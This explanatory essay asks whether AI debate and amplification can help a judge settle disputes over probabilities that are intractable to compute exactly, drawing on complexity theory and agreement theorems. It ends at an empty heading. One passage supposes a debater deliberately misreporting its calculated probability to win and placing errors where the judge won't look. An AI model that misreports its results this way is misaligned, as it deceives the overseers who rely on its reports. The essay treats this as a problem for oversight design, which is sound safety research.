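# Whether AI debate and amplification can settle disputes when exact inference is intractable

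## The dispute, the judge and the methods for helping the judge

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent makes dozens of choices that its instructions don't specify, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper. In 2018, researchers proposed three well-known remedies: debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. In each, a weaker judge relies on AI systems to do part of the checking.

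A disagreement about a probability is a hard case for all of these methods. Suppose two AI systems start from the same description of some part of the world and the same evidence, but one estimates the probability of a claim at 0.71 and the other at 0.58. Neither system can calculate it exactly. The judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, has to choose between the estimates without being able to work out the probability. The question is whether the judge, with the right kind of help, can tell which estimate is closer to the correct probability.

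### Three coins

A belief network is a standard way to write down such a description of the world. It consists of a set of variables, arrows between them, and for each variable its probabilities given its parents, meaning the variables whose arrows point to it. Take three fair coins, x, y and z, and read "x" as "x landed heads". The coins have no parents, and each has probability 1/2. A fourth variable, F, has arrows from all three coins and is true exactly when

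$$F = (x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or } z).$$

In words, at least one of x and y landed heads, and if x landed heads then z did too.

Someone throws the coins out of sight and reports only that F is true. That report is the evidence. The probability of a claim once the evidence is in is its posterior. Of the eight equally likely throws, four make F true:

| x | y | z |
|---|---|---|
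| tails | heads | tails |
| tails | heads | heads |
| heads | tails | heads |
| heads | heads | heads |

Coin y shows heads in three of the four throws that satisfy F, so the evidence raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. The textbook formula gives the same answer by dividing the probability that y and F are both true, 3/8, by the probability that F is true, 4/8. This is exact inference, and for fair coins it only requires counting the throws that satisfy F and those among them where y is heads.

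If there are 300 coins instead of three, and F is a longer formula of the same sort, there are $2^{300}$ possible throws, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need roughly $6 \times 10^{64}$ years to test them all.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that counts the satisfying throws in fewer steps than listing, provided that each bracket of the formula contains only a few coins. For n coins, OpenAI's method replaces the n in $2^n$ with a term on the order of $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a similar type of guarantee. This is a big theoretical advance, but the algorithms are still far from fast, and the bound guarantees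 no speedup at 300 coins because it leaves a constant unspecified. Everyday software already solves many large formulas by exploiting their structure, though no known method is quick on every formula. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat the standard technique at finding solutions in practice.

So a reasoner with limited time must use approximate inference, which means estimating the posterior within some error. One crude method is to simulate throws, discard those in which F is false, and report how often y is heads among the rest. A reasoner that keeps twenty throws might see 13 heads and report 0.65, while another that also keeps twenty might see 17 and report 0.85. Neither result would be surprising, and both reasoners used the right network, the right evidence and correct arithmetic. An approximate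 reasoner can therefore be wrong without having made an identifiable mistake.

### Grades of difficulty

The theorems about debate use terms from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with their size.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains this as time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Testing whether a particular throw of 300 coins satisfies the formula is an easy example.

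NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every set of 300 users.

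#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. "How many throws satisfy F?" is one, with the answer 4. The posterior of y is a ratio of two such counts, which makes a dispute about it unlike a dispute about whether a solution exists. A debater who says that a satisfying throw exists can produce one, and the judge can test it. A debater who says that 71% of the satisfying throws have y heads has no single throw to produce.

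PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. Counting is also in PSPACE, because a machine can go through all $2^{300}$ throws one at a time and store only the current throw and a running total.

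Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in early December 2026, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that nobody knows whether polynomial time is enough for #P either. "Intractable" therefore means that no fast general method is known and most experts expect none, although nobody has ruled one out.

Randomized checking uses random tests that a wrong answer is likely to fail. The classic example is matrix multiplication, which multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers to get a third. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the work of computing the product grows roughly as $n^{9/4}$ and no more slowly. To check a product that someone else supplies, one can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by the second table and then by the first, and compare the result with the supposed product times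 the column. This takes work proportional to $n^2$. A wrong product passes a single test at most half the time, and passes twenty independent tests less than once in a million. This is ideal for a judge, because checking takes less work than computing and the chance of error has a known limit.

### Who does what in each method

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards a debater for winning. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge must be able to decide the last small point,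 but doesn't have to survey every argument for every destination. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The honest debater is whichever one defends the correct answer. The rules don't assign either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer.

Irving and colleagues recognized that probabilistic arguments fit awkwardly into debate. Refuting one point is supposed to defeat an argument, but an argument that combines many weak pieces of evidence can survive the loss of one. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. They also wanted experiments before trusting such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

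*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a person works with copies of the model being trained and there is no contest. The person splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the answers this team would give, and the next round starts with the improved model. Training uses no outside reward. With the coins, the person might ask what happens if x is heads (two throws satisfy F, one of them with y heads) and what happens if x is tails (two throws, both with y heads), then add the counts to get three out of four. Splitting a claim into subclaims whose answers together determine the answer to the claim is called decomposition. The person has to find a good decomposition and combine the subanswers correctly, but the basic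 scheme includes no separate check on the subanswers.

Recursive reward modeling builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict a user's verdicts and its predictions serve as the reward for training an AI agent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose repeating this in stages, with each agent helping the user evaluate the next, more capable one. If the new agent writes research papers, for example, the helper might check whether that agent ran the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately. The helper receives its own reward for doing this simpler job well. The method depends on evaluation being easier than production, because the user has to be able to reach a sound verdict with the helper's assistance.

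Leike and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where the output gives an evaluator too little information. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. A bare probability seems to be a similar exception. A number such as 0.71 is no easier to check than to compute, so the judge also needs the systems to supply an argument or a record of their work.

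Most of the theory models the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers a single question in one step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question it might get. One debater has written a large piece of software, and the other claims to have found a bug. Their argument narrows from the program to one function, then to one step inside it, and finally to which version of a library the production system is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. The theorems assume that the oracle's answer is correct and do not estimate how often human judges make mistakes.

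### What it would mean to settle the dispute

One sense of "settled" is that somebody won. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes this by setting the first debater's expected payoff to the probability that the verifier (the algorithm standing in for the judge) accepts, and the second debater's to the probability that it does not. Under suitable assumptions, one can prove that the debater with the correct answer gets the larger payoff. Without those assumptions, a win shows little more than what the judge accepted. Even when a protocol works as designed, a debater can win with inaccurate claims. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues study, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims. It can compete as long as the opponent cannot tell those probabilities from the true ones, even if they are wrong in ways that neither side can detect.

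On a stricter reading, the question is whose estimate is nearer the exact posterior. If the estimates of 0.71 and 0.58 were about coin y, the first would be off by 0.04 and the second by 0.17. If the two systems compromised on 0.65, they would agree, but both would be off by 0.1. Looking at the coin would not help much either, since 3/4 was the right posterior even if y landed tails. Irving and colleagues remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A dispute over a posterior avoids that problem because it is about a pair of counts, and the formula fixes both. With 300 coins the exact posterior is just as definite, although nobody has calculated it.

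But the belief network may be inaccurate. Suppose that y is bent and lands heads only one time in five. The evidence then raises its probability of heads from 0.2 to 3/7 (about 0.43), but a system that did exact inference on the original network would still report 0.75. The system that reported 0.58 would be closer by luck, despite being worse at inference. A judge who checked every step of both calculations would not discover that y is bent, because both debaters assumed the coins were fair. To find out, someone would have to toss y many times and count the heads.

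## What is proved about the difficulty of probabilistic inference

Even if both debaters start from an accurate belief network (often called a Bayesian network), they still have to compute the posterior from it. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved several theorems about how hard that is. The theorems concern algorithms that accept any belief network and always finish in polynomial time. They rest on the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP, or on a similar one.

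### From a formula to a network

Gregory Cooper proved the first of these theorems in 1990. He showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given variable in a network has a probability greater than zero of being true. In *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and de Campos call a problem hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that each can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for Cooper's problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the search for 300 mutual friends.

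The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sets out a version of the construction. Each letter in the formula becomes a fair coin with no parents. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable of its own, whose parents are the parts it connects and whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, copied from the truth table of that word. In the three-coin example, one new variable stands for "x or y", another for "not x", a third for "not x or z", and the last, F, for the "and" that joins the two brackets. Once the coins have landed, everything else follows with certainty. For a formula with n coins,

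$$\Pr(F) = \frac{\text{number of throws that satisfy } F}{2^n},$$

which is 4/8 in the example. The probability is above zero exactly when at least one throw satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a throw exists is the satisfiability problem, and every problem in NP reduces to it.

The intermediate variables keep the probability tables small. If F had arrows directly from 300 coins, its table would need $2^{300}$ rows, too many to write down. With one variable for each connecting word, no variable has more than two parents and no table has more than four parent combinations. A formula with 300 coins and a thousand connecting words becomes 1,300 such tables. A judge could check and approve every table and still not know whether F can be true.

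### Counting is harder than finding

The exact probability of F times $2^n$ is the number of satisfying throws, so exact inference is at least as hard as counting them. Dan Roth proved that exact inference is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in #P and, apart from the final division by $2^n$, no harder. As far as anyone knows, this makes it much harder than the problems in NP. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that a machine that could get instant answers to a #P-complete problem could efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP near the bottom.

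Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Take the formula (x or y) and (y or z), where each variable is a coin and heads means true. Because the formula contains no "not", all heads satisfies it, and the same is true of any formula of this kind, however long. Counting the solutions requires splitting into cases. If y is heads, all four combinations of x and z work, and if y is tails, both x and z must be heads, so five of the eight possible throws satisfy the formula. With 300 coins and hundreds of overlapping brackets, the number of cases can become huge.

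In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993) proved that counting satisfying assignments is intractable for formulas without "not" and for Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if x and y, then z". Counting stays intractable even when every clause is very short and each variable appears only a few times. Roth also proved that approximating the count is intractable for most of these restricted formulas.

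### How good an estimate has to be

Exact inference is intractable in general, so the natural alternative is an estimate with a guaranteed error bound. The bound is commonly additive or relative. An estimate has additive error ε if it lies within ε of the true probability p, and relative error ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). The difference matters for rare events. If the true probability is 0.002, an estimate of 0.04 satisfies an additive bound of 0.05 but is twenty times the true value.

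Whether a fast general method exists depends on the kind of guarantee and on whether there is any evidence to take into account:

| | Fixed additive error below 1/2 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | fast, by sampling | NP-hard |
| Evidence | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The results in the relative-error column follow from Cooper's theorem. An estimate within any factor of the true probability must be zero if that probability is zero and positive if it is positive. A method with a relative-error guarantee could therefore be used to determine whether a formula can be satisfied.

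Estimating a probability to within a fixed additive error is easy when there is no evidence to condition on. A sampler simulates the whole network repeatedly, drawing each variable from its table after its parents, and reports how often the claim comes out true. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, 10,000 runs give an estimate within 0.05 of the truth at least 99% of the time. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of variables, although each run takes longer in a larger network. If F has a probability of $2^{-300}$, the sampler will report zero, which is well within the permitted error.

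Sampling becomes impractical at high precision, because halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Kwisthout points out that an estimate with additive error below $1/2^{n+1}$ would reveal the exact count, because one could round it to the nearest multiple of $1/2^n$. For three coins that means an error below 1/16, which is easy to reach, but for 300 coins the required error is far too small to reach by sampling.

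Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, once there is evidence to condition on, estimating a posterior within any fixed additive error below 1/2 is NP-hard. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one evidence variable and at most three parents per variable. The threshold can't be raised to 1/2, because answering "1/2" to every question is never off by more than that and requires no computation. If P differs from NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a fixed error below 1/2 on every network.

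The three coins show how even this weak guarantee would be enough to find a throw that makes F true. Suppose a fast method always comes within 0.49 of the posterior. Given that F is true, the probability that x is heads is 1/2, so the method may return anything from 0.01 to 0.99. If it returns 0.3, the true posterior is at most 0.79, so some satisfying throw must have x tails. We fix x as tails and ask for the probability that y is heads. Both remaining satisfying throws have y heads, so the posterior is 1 and the method must return at least 0.51. That rules out a posterior of 0, so we can safely fix y as heads. Either value of z then gives a satisfying throw.

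With 300 coins, the same procedure takes 300 questions and a final test of the resulting throw. If no throw satisfies the formula, the evidence is impossible and the method's answers are meaningless, but the final test will fail and show this. Even a very crude estimator of posteriors would therefore be enough to solve satisfiability. In formulas like these, changing one bracket can also move a posterior from 1 to 0, which is a problem for debate protocols that require conclusions not to depend on a few subclaims.

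Huggins explains that Dagum and Luby also showed that no fast randomized method can meet either kind of guarantee with high probability unless NP is contained in RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a fast randomized algorithm that sometimes misses a "yes" but never gives a false one. Most complexity theorists believe that RP equals P, so they consider it about as unlikely that RP contains NP as that P = NP.

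### What unlikely evidence does to sampling

The crude sampler from the three-coin example shows the trouble with evidence most clearly, because it throws away every draw that contradicts the evidence. Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks*, note that it keeps a draw with probability equal to the prior probability of the evidence. When F has a probability of 1/2, the sampler keeps half the draws. Suppose instead that the evidence is forty independent yes-or-no observations, each with an even chance of turning out as it did. Together they have a probability of $2^{-40}$, so the sampler keeps about one draw in 1.1 trillion. At a million draws per second, it would need roughly 350 years to collect 10,000 usable ones.

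A patient's file or the log of a software failure can easily contain more than forty observations. Ordinary events can produce evidence this improbable, because almost any detailed record is improbable in advance.

Sampling can estimate each of the two probabilities in the textbook formula to within a small additive error, but Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, warn that dividing two such estimates does not in general give a usable estimate of the posterior. If both probabilities are near $2^{-40}$ and the permitted error is 0.001, both estimates may well be zero, which leaves their ratio undefined.

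A better sampler, likelihood weighting, keeps every draw. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws only the others, and weights each draw by the probability of the observations given their parents in that draw. This helps when the evidence is noisy. If a symptom appears in 30% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, observing the symptom gives each draw a weight of 0.3 or 0.1, so every draw contributes to the estimate. Likelihood weighting doesn't help in the coin network, because F is either certain or impossible once its parents have values. Each draw therefore gets a weight of 1 or 0, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as discarding the draw.

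Importance sampling also alters the probabilities used to draw the unobserved variables, then corrects for the alteration in the weights. If it drew each combination in proportion to its probability given the evidence, the estimate of the evidence's probability would have no random error. But calculating that ideal distribution exactly would already reveal the probability being estimated. Cheng and Druzdzel (2011), in *AIS-BN*, therefore used an algorithm that learns better sampling probabilities as it runs.

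They tested the new algorithm on three large networks built for real use, with evidence whose probability was as low as $10^{-41}$. One network, part of a medical model called CPCS, had 179 variables and more than $10^{61}$ possible combinations of values, so a million samples cover only about $10^{-55}$ of them. In most test cases the new algorithm was over a hundred times more precise than likelihood weighting and another standard method. These results don't conflict with Dagum and Luby's theorem, because good performance on three networks doesn't imply good performance on all networks.

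### Networks on which inference is fast

The theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they allow exceptions for particular kinds of network. The best-understood exception is networks of low treewidth. Treewidth is defined on the graph formed by linking every two parents of the same variable and turning all the arrows into plain lines. The variables are covered with overlapping groups arranged in a tree, so that any two linked variables share a group and the groups containing any one variable are connected in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

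Suppose a network describes whether it rains on each of 300 successive days, and each day depends only on the day before. Groups of two neighbouring days cover every dependency, so the treewidth is 1. An exact algorithm can go along the chain and pass a small summary from each pair to the next, which means it handles 299 tables of four entries instead of listing all $2^{300}$ possible histories.

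Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag report in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the standard exact algorithm takes time exponential only in the treewidth and linear in the size of the network. At a treewidth of 20, the largest group of yes-or-no variables has about two million combinations, which a computer can handle easily. At a treewidth of 100, it has more than $10^{30}$.

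The same three researchers also proved a converse, that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can handle large treewidth in polynomial time. But their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that satisfiability with three literals per clause and n variables takes at least on the order of $c^n$ steps for some constant c greater than 1. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 refute that hypothesis, since their step counts eventually fall below $c^n$ for every such c. The proof therefore no longer establishes the converse.

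The new algorithms reduce the exponent so little that a slightly weaker version of the result might well hold under a weaker conjecture, though this would still need a proof. The tractability of inference at low treewidth never depended on the hypothesis, and neither did the theorems of Cooper, Roth, or Dagum and Luby. Kwisthout and colleagues remarked that an algorithm of this kind would contradict the hypothesis but not P ≠ NP.

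A second exception concerns the probabilities in the tables. The hard networks above are full of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, gave a randomized algorithm that is provably fast on networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Whether a network qualifies depends on its local variance bound. For each value of each variable, the highest probability of that value as the variable's parents vary is divided by the lowest, and the bound is the largest of these ratios. It is at most 3 if every probability in the network lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and it has no limit in a network with zeros. A small probability is harmless if it varies by only a small factor. For example, one that ranges from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2.

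The algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting. It estimates the joint probability of the claim and the evidence by fixing both and averaging the weights, estimates the probability of the evidence by fixing the evidence alone, and divides the first estimate by the second. The weights can't differ by too large a factor, so their average converges quickly. The algorithm stops once the suitably scaled weights add up to a total that depends only on the desired error and the permitted chance of failure.

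There is another condition that is easy to miss. Dagum and Luby's abstract promises speed on all networks without extreme probabilities, but Kwisthout lists a small number of evidence variables among the requirements. Pradhan and Dagum give a formula that shows why. Let Γ be the local variance bound, k the number of evidence and query variables together, ε the relative error and δ the chance of failure. The number of samples needed is then at most

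$$\frac{4\,\Gamma^k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For a ratio of 3, an error of 10% and a failure chance of 1%, one query with four observations takes at most about 515,000 samples. With forty observations, the bound rises to about $8 \times 10^{22}$. Pradhan and Dagum stress that the bound is pessimistic and that the stopping rule usually ends the run far sooner. Still, if the amount of evidence is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard again for any ratio above 1. A plausible explanation is that many noisy observations can pin down the unobserved variables almost as tightly as one certain observation.

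Some networks fit neither exception and still cause no trouble in practice. Worst-case hardness means that every fast method fails on some networks, which may be common or rare. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* makes this point when it introduces exact algorithms that exploit independence between variables.

Dagum and Horvitz (2013), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, call the theorems "sobering" but say they do not make work on faster inference pointless. Their method measures how strongly the variables in a particular network depend on one another and uses this to find the few that cause most of the difficulty. It then solves the problem separately for each combination of those variables' values. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 subproblems, and the method takes a weighted average of their answers. The weights are probabilities that also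 have to be estimated, so splitting the problem helps only if a few variables cause most of the difficulty.

### Approximation is not a cure by itself

People who use probabilistic models often answer the hardness results by saying that their systems only approximate. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object to this answer in cognitive science, where researchers model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and then explain away the amount of computation required. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the observations, which is a different task from estimating a posterior. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability is at least q, for any q strictly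 between 0 and 1.

Modelers may well reply that their approximate algorithms run quickly and give good answers. The letter argues convincingly that these algorithms do well on a restricted range of inputs, while the model as stated covers every input. The restriction makes the computation feasible, and a suitable one, such as low treewidth, may make even exact inference feasible. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij want modelers to state the restriction and prove that it helps.

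In a dispute between two AI systems, it is likewise reasonable to ask a debater which feature of the network makes its method accurate. "I used an approximate method" is no reason to believe an estimate of 0.71, since the theorems cover approximate methods too. "The treewidth is 12" would be a good answer, and a judge could check it by going through a proposed set of groups. "The evidence has a probability of about 1/50" would also be good, though the debater would have to support that number.

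### From "hard in the worst case" to "distrust the estimate"

One critic of longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a major moral priority, draws a much stronger conclusion from Cooper's theorem. The argument assumes that a sufficiently terrible event deserves costly precautions if it has any chance of happening, and none if it has no chance. Following that advice requires knowing which events have some chance of happening, and if P differs from NP, no fast general method can determine this for every theory of the world. The critic concludes that longtermism may fail to guide action, and that people should be very skeptical of probabilities that experts assign without a well-tested model to events such as an AI catastrophe.

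If precautions are worthwhile only above some minimum probability, a forecaster needs to know only whether the risk exceeds that threshold, but deciding this is also NP-hard. Without evidence, the difficulty is confined to probabilities very close to the threshold, and sampling can easily tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk. But forecasters do want to take evidence into account, and then Dagum and Luby's theorem applies. Rare catastrophes also require more precise estimates, which take much longer to compute. If a sampler takes one minute to reach an error of 0.05, it needs four minutes for 0.025 and about 174 days for 0.0001.

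Readers of the argument pointed out its main weakness, which is that nobody forecasts with an arbitrary network. Anyone who gets a probability out of a model must be using one that allows it, typically a network with few arrows. The theorems do not establish whether inference on those networks is hard. The rain network has 300 variables and its posteriors are computed exactly, yet anyone who distrusted all estimates because of worst-case hardness would have to distrust these too. Worst-case hardness is therefore not a general reason for distrust. Whether to trust a particular estimate depends on whether its network is one of the hard ones and whether the method is known to work on it.

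The critic replies that the choice of a sparse network itself needs justification. It is easy to draw five variables, label one "AI catastrophe", and calculate its probability to ten decimal places, but doing so gives nobody a reason to believe the result. The critic argues that there are models supported by data for climate change, but nothing comparable for AI catastrophe. Defenders of forecasting reply that people can reasonably assign probabilities without a detailed model, and that forecasters' past record is evidence of how far to trust them.

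The demand for a justification is fair, but it has little to do with computational complexity. Exact inference also went wrong on the bent coin, so the demand would apply even if inference required no computation.

The complexity returns when a reasoner has to choose a network. If its full model of the world is a dense network, it may delete arrows until the calculation becomes feasible. The answer is then exact for the simplified network but off by an unknown amount for the original. Two AI systems could start from the same dense network, delete different arrows, calculate without error, and arrive at probabilities of 0.71 and 0.58. To choose between them, a judge would need to find out which of the deleted arrows mattered.

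## What it means for two approximate reasoners to disagree

Two systems might arrive at 0.71 and 0.58 because they deleted different arrows, because they have different evidence or different models, or because one of them is misreporting its result. A judge's options depend on the cause.

### Four sources of disagreement

Disagreements that come from different evidence are the easiest to resolve. Suppose both systems are given that F is true, but one is also given that x landed heads and the other that z landed heads. Of the four throws that satisfy F, two have x heads, and one of those also has y heads, so the first system should report a probability of 1/2 that y is heads. Three have z heads, and two of those also have y heads, so the second should report 2/3. Both answers are correct given each system's evidence. The judge can tell the systems to pool their evidence and recalculate, which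 works unless the evidence is too large to share or one side withholds some.

The systems may instead have different models or different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. For example, one might believe that coin y is fair and the other that it is biased. A judge can compare the two networks table by table, find the entry that differs, and ask someone to toss y. Many important claims can't be tested this way, and then the judge can only report that the answer depends on a disputed assumption.

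Systems with the same model and evidence can still make different approximation errors. The two samplers that reported 0.65 and 0.85 together got 30 heads in 40 throws, which happens to be exactly 0.75. Pooling helps because their errors are random and independent. It does little for two systems that deleted different arrows, since each will repeat its own error however often it runs. If inference in the larger networks is still feasible, the judge could ask the systems to restore the arrows a few at a time and see how far each estimate moves.

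The last source of disagreement is bad faith. A system might calculate 0.75 but report 0.58 because it expects the judge to prefer that number, and debate rewards systems for winning. The judge doesn't have to know the motive, because a dishonest number fails the same tests as a mistaken one. But a dishonest debater will put its errors where it expects nobody to look. So although a fixed list of checks may be enough for accidental errors, deliberate ones require checks that the opponent chooses or that the debater can't predict.

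Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, describe a less deliberate kind of bad faith. They argue that people typically disagree because each assumes they reason better than others, while disapproving of that assumption in anyone else. In one survey they cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

### Why ideal reasoners would agree

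In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that one of these sources cannot sustain a disagreement by itself. His theorem concerns Bayesians, idealized reasoners who calculate every posterior exactly. If two of them have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

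The proof starts with the set of all possible worlds in which it is common knowledge that one reasoner, Alice, estimates the claim's probability as p and the other, Bob, estimates it as q. Alice may have different reasons for her estimate in different parts of this set, but it is p everywhere, so the probability of the claim over the whole set must also be p. By the same argument, it must be q. Both numbers are the probability of the same claim, given the same set of worlds and the same prior, so p = q.

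In the coin example, Alice and Bob can do this by exchanging only numbers. Alice knows that x is heads and says 1/2. Bob knows that z is heads and started at 2/3. He reasons that if x were tails, Alice would have said 1, because y is heads in both throws that satisfy F with x tails. He concludes that x is heads and moves to 1/2. Alice learns nothing from Bob, since F and x heads already imply z heads. They now agree on the posterior that their combined evidence supports, whereas averaging their original numbers would have given the wrong answer, 7/12.

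Cowen and Hanson report that the result still holds when many of its assumptions are weakened. Alice and Bob don't have to be certain that the other is honest or that they heard each other correctly. If they give such problems a small chance, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. The common prior is the assumption that makes a big difference.

The theory also predicts how Bayesians should converse. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she should not be able to predict whether it will be above or below hers. People usually stay on their own side instead. A judge could look for this pattern in a transcript.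 If each system's replies stay predictably on its own side, the two are not exchanging estimates as Bayesians with a common prior would, though the judge can't tell from this alone which of them is at fault.

### The number of messages and the cost of computing them

Alice and Bob could always agree by telling each other everything they know, but that might take years. Aaronson asked how long it takes if they only take turns stating their current estimates. He says that they (ε, δ)-agree when their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ, where the probability is taken over their shared prior. He proved that they reach this point after at most

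$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To be within 0.05 of each other with probability 90%, they need at most 4,000 messages, whether the facts they know fill a page or a library.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all possible worlds. When Alice states her estimate, Bob updates his using all the information in hers. The average square of his new estimate then exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared difference between them. As long as their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average square. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, and the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages.

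The estimates they exchange could be long decimals, but Aaronson showed that two bits per message are enough, though the bound on the number of messages then has a larger constant factor. Each side only says whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation so far.

Computing the messages is much harder than sending them, so Aaronson also considered agents with limited computing power. These agents can evaluate the disputed quantity for any fully specified state of the world, and can draw random states in proportion to their probability given either agent's evidence. They can only estimate their expectations, and a tiny error could change a message from "close" to "well above". Aaronson therefore had even ideal agents add random noise to their messages to mask small errors. The limited agents can then imitate ideal ones so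 well that a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The computation required doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical".

For reasoners with a belief network, the assumption about drawing states is the bigger problem. An agent that could quickly draw states in this way could estimate any posterior by counting, and Dagum and Luby's theorem rules out a fast general method for doing so unless NP is contained in RP. Aaronson's result therefore assumes agents who can already make such estimates quickly. He defends the assumption by arguing that without it, the agents could hardly form estimates before they began talking. He leaves open whether a prior in compact form, such as a belief network, would allow a more efficient procedure.

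### When the disagreement is about error

Two systems with the same network and the same formula have the same information about the world, so ideal Bayesians in their position would agree before exchanging any messages. If the two systems sincerely report probabilities of 0.71 and 0.58, the difference must come from their computations.

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) studied "Bayesian wannabes", agents that would like to give the estimates of a perfect Bayesian but lack the computing power. He proved that if two wannabes have a common prior in mind and agree that their estimates pass certain easily computed consistency tests, they can agree to disagree about a variable only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

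An average error, like the thousandth digit of pi, is the same in every possible world, so private information about the world is irrelevant to it. Two wannabes who both know that they disagree about the age of a car must therefore also disagree about the average error of one of them. Learning more about the car is not enough to resolve this second disagreement.

This is useful because a judge can measure average errors. A network with twenty coins has about a million possible throws, and a computer can count them all. The judge could run both systems on a thousand such networks and compare their estimates with the exact posteriors. If one system is too low by 0.12 on average and the other by 0.01, the judge has a good reason to favour the second when nobody can calculate the answer.

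The test is limited because small networks may be easier in ways that favor one method, and because averaging can hide large errors. A method that is too high by 0.3 half the time and too low by 0.3 the other half has an average error of zero. Aaronson makes a different objection, that Hanson's theorem gives wannabes who agree about all such world-independent quantities no procedure for reaching agreement on the original question. The theorem is also less informative in the case of the 300 coins, because once the formula is fixed, the posterior of y is itself a fact of arithmetic, so the dispute was about computation from the start.

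### Agreement without a common prior

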